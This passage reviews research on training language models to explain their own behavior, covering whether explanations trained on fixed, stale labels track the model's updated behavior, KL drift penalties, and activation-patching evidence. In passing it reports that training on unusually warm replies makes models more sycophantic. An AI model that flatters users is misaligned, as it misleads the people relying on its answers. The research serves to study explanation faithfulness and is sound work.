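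Another objection is that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and each model resembles itself most. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this objection to earlier work by Song and colleagues, and replies that a model has special access to its own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show awareness of its own processing. If resemblance explains the advantage, that would help with stale labels, because a model always resembles its current self and so would keep the advantage after an update.

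Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation of the model's own internal states. Self-simulation gives the model information that an outsider can't get from the prompt, but the model only computes an ordinary answer and extracts a property of it. They compare this to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value is too high. The rule could be reliable without the system monitoring itself in any richer sense.

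This is a reasonable objection to calling the result introspection, but it doesn't count against the finding that self-predictions follow a change in behavior. If a model predicts its answer by simulating itself, the prediction changes when the answer does, whether or not the model represents its own states. Singh and colleagues' experiments also tested other claims, such as whether models can detect when researchers alter their internal states, so they don't bear directly on the before-and-after result.

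They also point out that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general ability. A developer who wants accurate reports might be happy with such a mechanism, but would have to check that it works for every kind of report that matters, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it often won't.

Later comparisons with outside models have not settled how common privileged access is. Naphade and colleagues found that models without special training predicted their own behavior somewhat better than other models did. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behavior, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model could after training on the same data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

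## How fixed explanation labels can yield up-to-date explanations

GPT-4o's self-predictions shifted when its behavior changed, but most of them were still wrong afterward. Guo and colleagues found a stronger effect for explanations. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior and never updated them. The training changed the behavior somewhat, and where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model usually gave the one that fit its new behavior rather than the one it was trained on. They call this introspective coupling, and conclude that developers don't have to keep updating explanation labels during training.

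### Explaining the effect of a hint

The method comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then asked the same questions without the hint. They trained a second copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. The copy got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a Llama model trained the same way. Qwen without this training got both right only 8.9 percent of the time, mostly because it rarely predicted any change.

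The labels in that study stayed accurate because they described a saved copy of Qwen that never changed. But the copy that learned to explain may no longer have behaved like the saved one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. Belinda Li, the study's lead author, writes in an essay, *Introspective Interpretability*, that a developer can regenerate the labels continuously or periodically, or keep the original ones and hope that the behavior doesn't shift too much.

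Hase and Potts (2026) periodically regenerated the explanation labels in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answer to a changed prompt. In each of up to six rounds, they ran the current model with and without a hint, had it rewrite any reasoning that misled the other model, and trained on the results. They also mixed in the model's own answers to the prompts without hints to keep those answers stable.

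Guo and colleagues instead kept the original labels and measured what happened.

### Fixed labels and a penalty on drift

In the running example, removing the hint would change the answer from A to B according to the old label, but the trained model answers B either way. When asked about the hint, the model replies that removing it would leave its answer at B, which is true of its current behavior and contradicts the old label.

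Guo and colleagues measured this on questions held out from training. Each held-out question has an old label, which is the explanation that would have been right for the original model. A model that had only learned to describe the original would give that explanation.

The training minimizes:

loss = explanation error + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The explanation error is low when the model gives high probability to the fixed labels. The second term is a penalty for changing the answers themselves. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

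KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all answers of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the original model's probability for an answer and q is the current model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If the original model gave A 80 percent and B 20 percent, and the current model gives each 50 percent, the divergence is 0.19. If the current model instead gives A 20 percent and B 80 percent, it is 0.83. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

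The penalty doesn't stop all drift, because it applies only to training prompts and barely restrains switches between nearly tied answers. Going from 51 percent A to 49 percent A changes the most likely answer but adds less than 0.001 to the divergence. On about 80 percent of held-out questions, the trained model gave the same answers as the original both with and without the hint.

### How often the explanations followed the new behavior

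Guo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three tasks. The table's last column covers only cases where the old and new behavior require different explanations.

| Task | What is removed from the prompt | What the model explains | Disagreements settled in favor of current behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | A suggested answer | Which answer it picks | 79% |
| Reddit posts about personal conflicts | An instruction that frames the story | Whether it blames the poster | 82% |
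| Requests it might refuse | A description of the user's role | Whether it refuses | 63% |

Cases where the model's behavior changed during training best show whether its explanations track that behavior or repeat the old labels. In all three tasks, most explanations in these cases fit the new behavior. On the exam questions, 88 percent of all explanations matched the model's current behavior and 78.5 percent matched the original model's. With only a few examples in the prompt and no training, the original model explained itself correctly 14 to 18 percent of the time.

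The lower figure for refusals may partly reflect noise. An exam answer is a single letter, but for refusals Guo and colleagues sampled a free-form response and had another model judge whether it was a refusal. Some apparent changes in behavior could come from the sampling or the judge, and we wouldn't expect the explanations to match those changes.

Without the penalty, the model's explanations instead fit its original behavior better than its current behavior. Its behavior had also drifted much further. During training on the exam questions, agreement with the original model's answers fell to about 54 percent, compared with 86 percent with the penalty. Most of the drift happened in the first 1,000 steps and affected the answers to questions with hints.

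With the penalty, the effect also appeared on the exam questions in four other models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

### Whether the new behavior was easier to explain

The two controls described earlier suggest that the new behavior had not simply become easier to explain. The outside explainer, a fresh copy of the original Qwen trained on the new behavior and the matching explanations, was right about the trained model 78.5 percent of the time. The trained model scored the same on the original's explanations, but was right about itself 88 percent of the time.

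The trained model also did well both when removing the hint changed its answer and when it didn't, scoring above 88 percent on a measure that counts missed cases and false alarms.

The outside explainer also amounts to one round of relabeling, because it started from the original model and learned from labels measured on the trained one. Its explanations again fit its own behavior better than those labels did. Relabeling once therefore didn't make the labels match the model, because the new model's behavior also moved away from the new labels.

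### How closely the labels have to match the model

Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that coupling depends on how well the labels match the model's behavior at each point in training. One way to understand this is that the model can either simulate an answer or recall a stored description. Simulation gives low error as long as most labels match the model's own answers. If the behavior drifts far from the labels, simulation produces many errors, and training favors a stored description of the original model.

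The first test of the hypothesis varied the penalty weight λ over five orders of magnitude. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005 and persisted at higher values. The model's behavior became much closer to the original model's at about the same value of λ. This fits the hypothesis, but the labels came from the original model, so the experiment can't show whether the model has to stay close to the labels or to the original model.

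To separate the effect of label agreement from that of closeness to the original model, the researchers recomputed the labels at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the current model and the rest were random wrong explanations. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent of the labels agreed. At 60 percent or less, the explanations matched neither the current nor the original behavior well. The model's behavior matched the original's only about half the time at every level of agreement, so closeness to the original can't explain the difference.

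The 70 percent threshold probably doesn't apply generally. Guo and colleagues ran this experiment at five times their usual learning rate, because at the usual rate even many wrong labels did little harm to the explanations. Random errors also differ from stale labels, which still follow a consistent pattern the model can learn.

Their next experiment suggests that the pattern matters. They replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, while the penalty still kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. The two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53 percent of questions, well below the threshold. Coupling still appeared with every mixture, including the one with only Llama's labels.

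When Qwen was trained only on Llama's labels, its explanations matched its own behavior 69 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when it was trained on its own labels. If Qwen had only learned to explain Llama, the figure would probably have been close to 53 percent. The 19-point drop is fairly small given that nearly half of Llama's labels were wrong about Qwen, but it is still a substantial drawback of reusing another model's labels.

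Training Qwen on Llama's explanations didn't make it behave more like Llama. Qwen's answers matched Llama's about 55 percent of the time whatever the mixture, and the penalty discouraged such a change throughout. The result also addresses a concern from the research on models that change to fit their reports, which is that training could have made Llama's explanations true of Qwen by changing Qwen's behavior.

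### Explaining behavior learned from other training

The drift in these experiments was a side effect of explanation training. Guo and colleagues also tested whether explanations follow changes that come from other training data. They trained Qwen on the exam explanations as before and, at the same time, on invented science questions full of made-up terms, which came with answers but no explanations.

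The researchers then added hints to the invented questions and asked the model how removing the hints would change its answers. It was right 90.5 percent of the time on questions whose answers it had practiced, and 79.8 percent of the time on new invented questions. A second model, which had the same explanation training but no training on invented questions, explained the first model's behavior no better than chance.

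The result on new questions is more informative because the training data doesn't contain answers to them. These questions have no correct answers, and the model chose each of the four options almost equally often without a hint but nearly always followed a hint when given one. Someone who knew this could predict that removing the hint would usually change the answer, but would have to guess the new one. The model must therefore have drawn on something about its own response to each question.

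Guo and colleagues also combined explanation training with more realistic data. They mixed the exam explanations with either ordinary chatbot conversations or unusually warm replies, which make models more sycophantic. They mixed the refusal explanations with either general web text or blunt refusals of harmful requests. In all four cases the model's behavior shifted, and its explanations fit the new behavior better than they fit the original behavior. They also fit the new behavior better than the explanations of a model that hadn't trained on the added data did.

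The models mostly kept their general ability. In the two combinations checked, scores on most standard tests improved or stayed within about two points of the original model's. But the model trained on refusal explanations and web text lost about five points on grade-school mathematics and seven on a test of truthfulness.

### Evidence from inside the model

If the model explains itself by working out its own answer, the explanation and the answer should depend on some of the same internal computation. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another and seeing what changes.

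They paired exam questions that had the same hint but different explanations, so that removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They copied the model's internal state at one layer and one word position from the first question's run into the second's, then measured how far this moved the model's answer and explanation toward those of the first question. They repeated this for many layers and positions and checked whether the ones that most affected the answer also most affected the explanation.

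The correlation was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 for the model trained without it, and 0.20 for the untrained model. Some positions probably matter for almost any output, which alone would produce some correlation. But the untrained model's low correlation suggests this effect accounts for little of the 0.89.

This test used the model's answer with the hint present, but an explanation also has to give the answer without the hint. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with that second answer, the evidence was weaker. Copying from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't changed answers and explanations together, but copying in the other direction did not, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The test was also noisier, because the copied positions no longer contained the same words in both prompts. The experiments therefore show that explanations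 share computation with the hinted answer, but only partly support the idea that the model works out its answer without the hint.

### Results that don't fit the hypothesis

Two experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that agreement between labels and behavior does not fully explain why the explanations fit the model's current behavior better than its original behavior. The first used LoRA, whose rank limits how many independent ways it can change each layer. At ranks 32, 64 and 80, the explanations fit the current behavior no better than the original, or slightly worse. They fit the current behavior better at rank 96, and the difference grew up to rank 256, the highest tried.

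The low-rank models drifted less than the fully trained one, so their labels should have agreed with their behavior more and, under the hypothesis, produced coupling. They still drifted somewhat, so a lack of change to track doesn't fully explain why coupling was absent. Its absence at low rank matters in practice because developers often use low ranks to save memory. Hase and Potts, for example, used rank 32. Guo and colleagues varied the rank only for Qwen3-8B on the exam questions, so the necessary rank may differ for other models and tasks.

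The second experiment varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The lowest rate produced no coupling. At higher rates the model drifted further from its original behavior, so more of its labels were stale. The explanations also matched the model's current behavior better than its original behavior by a wider margin, whereas the hypothesis predicts that coupling would weaken.

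Part of this growth may be arithmetic. The two scores can differ only on questions where the correct explanation has changed, so:

gap = share of explanations that changed × (share settled for the new − share settled for the old)

Suppose the model gives the new explanation in 70 percent of these cases and the old one in 20 percent. The gap is 5 points if 10 percent of the explanations have changed and 20 points if 40 percent have. More drift can therefore widen the gap even if the model is no better at following it. The result still counts against the hypothesis, because if the hypothesis were true, the model should have stopped favoring its new behavior after that much drift.

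The gap can also widen while the explanations get worse. As the learning rate rose, they became less accurate about both the current and the original behavior, but accuracy about the original fell faster. The usual, fairly low rate generally gave the most accurate explanations.

Guo and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of their abstract that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behavior. They dropped "only" in the later version, which fits the learning-rate result better.

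### Related experiments by other groups

No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments. The closest study is *Would this change your answer?*, which also trains models to predict how a change to the prompt would affect them, but uses a much wider range of changes. An AI investigator looks for odd behavior in real conversations, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in 1 of 30.

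One version of this training included a KL penalty, here on ordinary chat. The penalty kept the model very close to the original, with a divergence of about 0.03, roughly what results from storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. But it didn't make the predictions more accurate. The study used LoRA at rank 64 and didn't check whether the predictions fit the trained model's behavior better than the original model's, so it neither confirms nor contradicts introspective coupling.

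The paper argues that labels don't need refreshing with this method either, but for a different reason. If the penalty keeps the model's behavior almost unchanged, the labels stay accurate and there is no new behavior for the explanations to reflect. A developer could then add explanation training after all other training without changing how the model behaves for users.

In the paper, neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, which is harder to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' account. If explanations reuse the computation behind a model's answers, each model should predict itself better than the other can. Li and colleagues did find this advantage with the same two models on exam hints. The paper suggests that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model needs more data to show it when the questions are more varied.

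In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of fixed labels, arguing that a developer can't compute labels once and reuse them across models or training steps because an explanation's accuracy depends on what the current model does. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for mentioning an inserted word or a user's opinion only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between what influenced the models and what they mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66.

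However, Cheah and colleagues used influence labels from the original model. They warn that some of the improvement may come from the models' decisions drifting toward those labels, but they didn't measure the drift. They also say in one place that their evaluation used the trained model's current decisions, and in another that it used the original model's. Their results therefore can't show whether the explanations followed the models' behavior, but measuring the trained models again would.

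### Whether developers can stop refreshing labels

Guo and colleagues show that a model can give mostly accurate explanations after training on fixed labels. To show that fresh labels are unnecessary, they would also need to compare it with a model trained on fresh labels under the same conditions. They recomputed labels at every step only in the agreement experiment, where the higher learning rate caused much more drift. Fresh labels might raise accuracy on the exam questions above 88 percent, or make no difference. They seem more likely to help with refusals, where over a third of disagreements didn't go in favor of current behavior.

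The timing of the training also limits the claim. In all of the experiments with added data, explanation training and the penalty continued while the other training changed the model. If a developer finishes explanation training and updates the model months later, nothing keeps the explanations tied to the behavior during the update. Binder and colleagues tested that order with short self-predictions, and their models lost the ability to predict themselves when the later training was too extensive.

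Each model also learned to answer only one kind of question about one kind of change to a prompt, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether broader training would give the same result. Hase and Potts's results suggest that broader training could be harder. Their method improved a monitor's score by 35 points when the changes were planted hints, but predictions about more general changes to a question by only about 2 points. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. Scores rose from 34 to 72 percent for hints in favor of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent for hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

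The labels also need enough variety. In the refusal data, removing the user's role almost never turned a helpful response into a refusal, and the model never learned to predict this change. If a later update made the change common, the model's explanations would probably miss it.

None of the three tasks involves a model's knowledge of what it knows. Binder and colleagues' models mostly failed to predict whether their answers would be correct, so there is little reason yet to expect a model trained on outdated "I don't know" labels to give up-to-date answers in the same way.

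A developer who stops refreshing the training labels still has to measure the current model to find out whether its explanations match its behavior. This takes far fewer labels than training does. Guo and colleagues trained on about 12,600 exam questions. If a fifth of the correct explanations had changed, retesting 500 questions would find about 100 changed cases. From those, the developer could estimate, to within about 8 percentage points, how often the model's explanation matches its current behavior rather than the old label.
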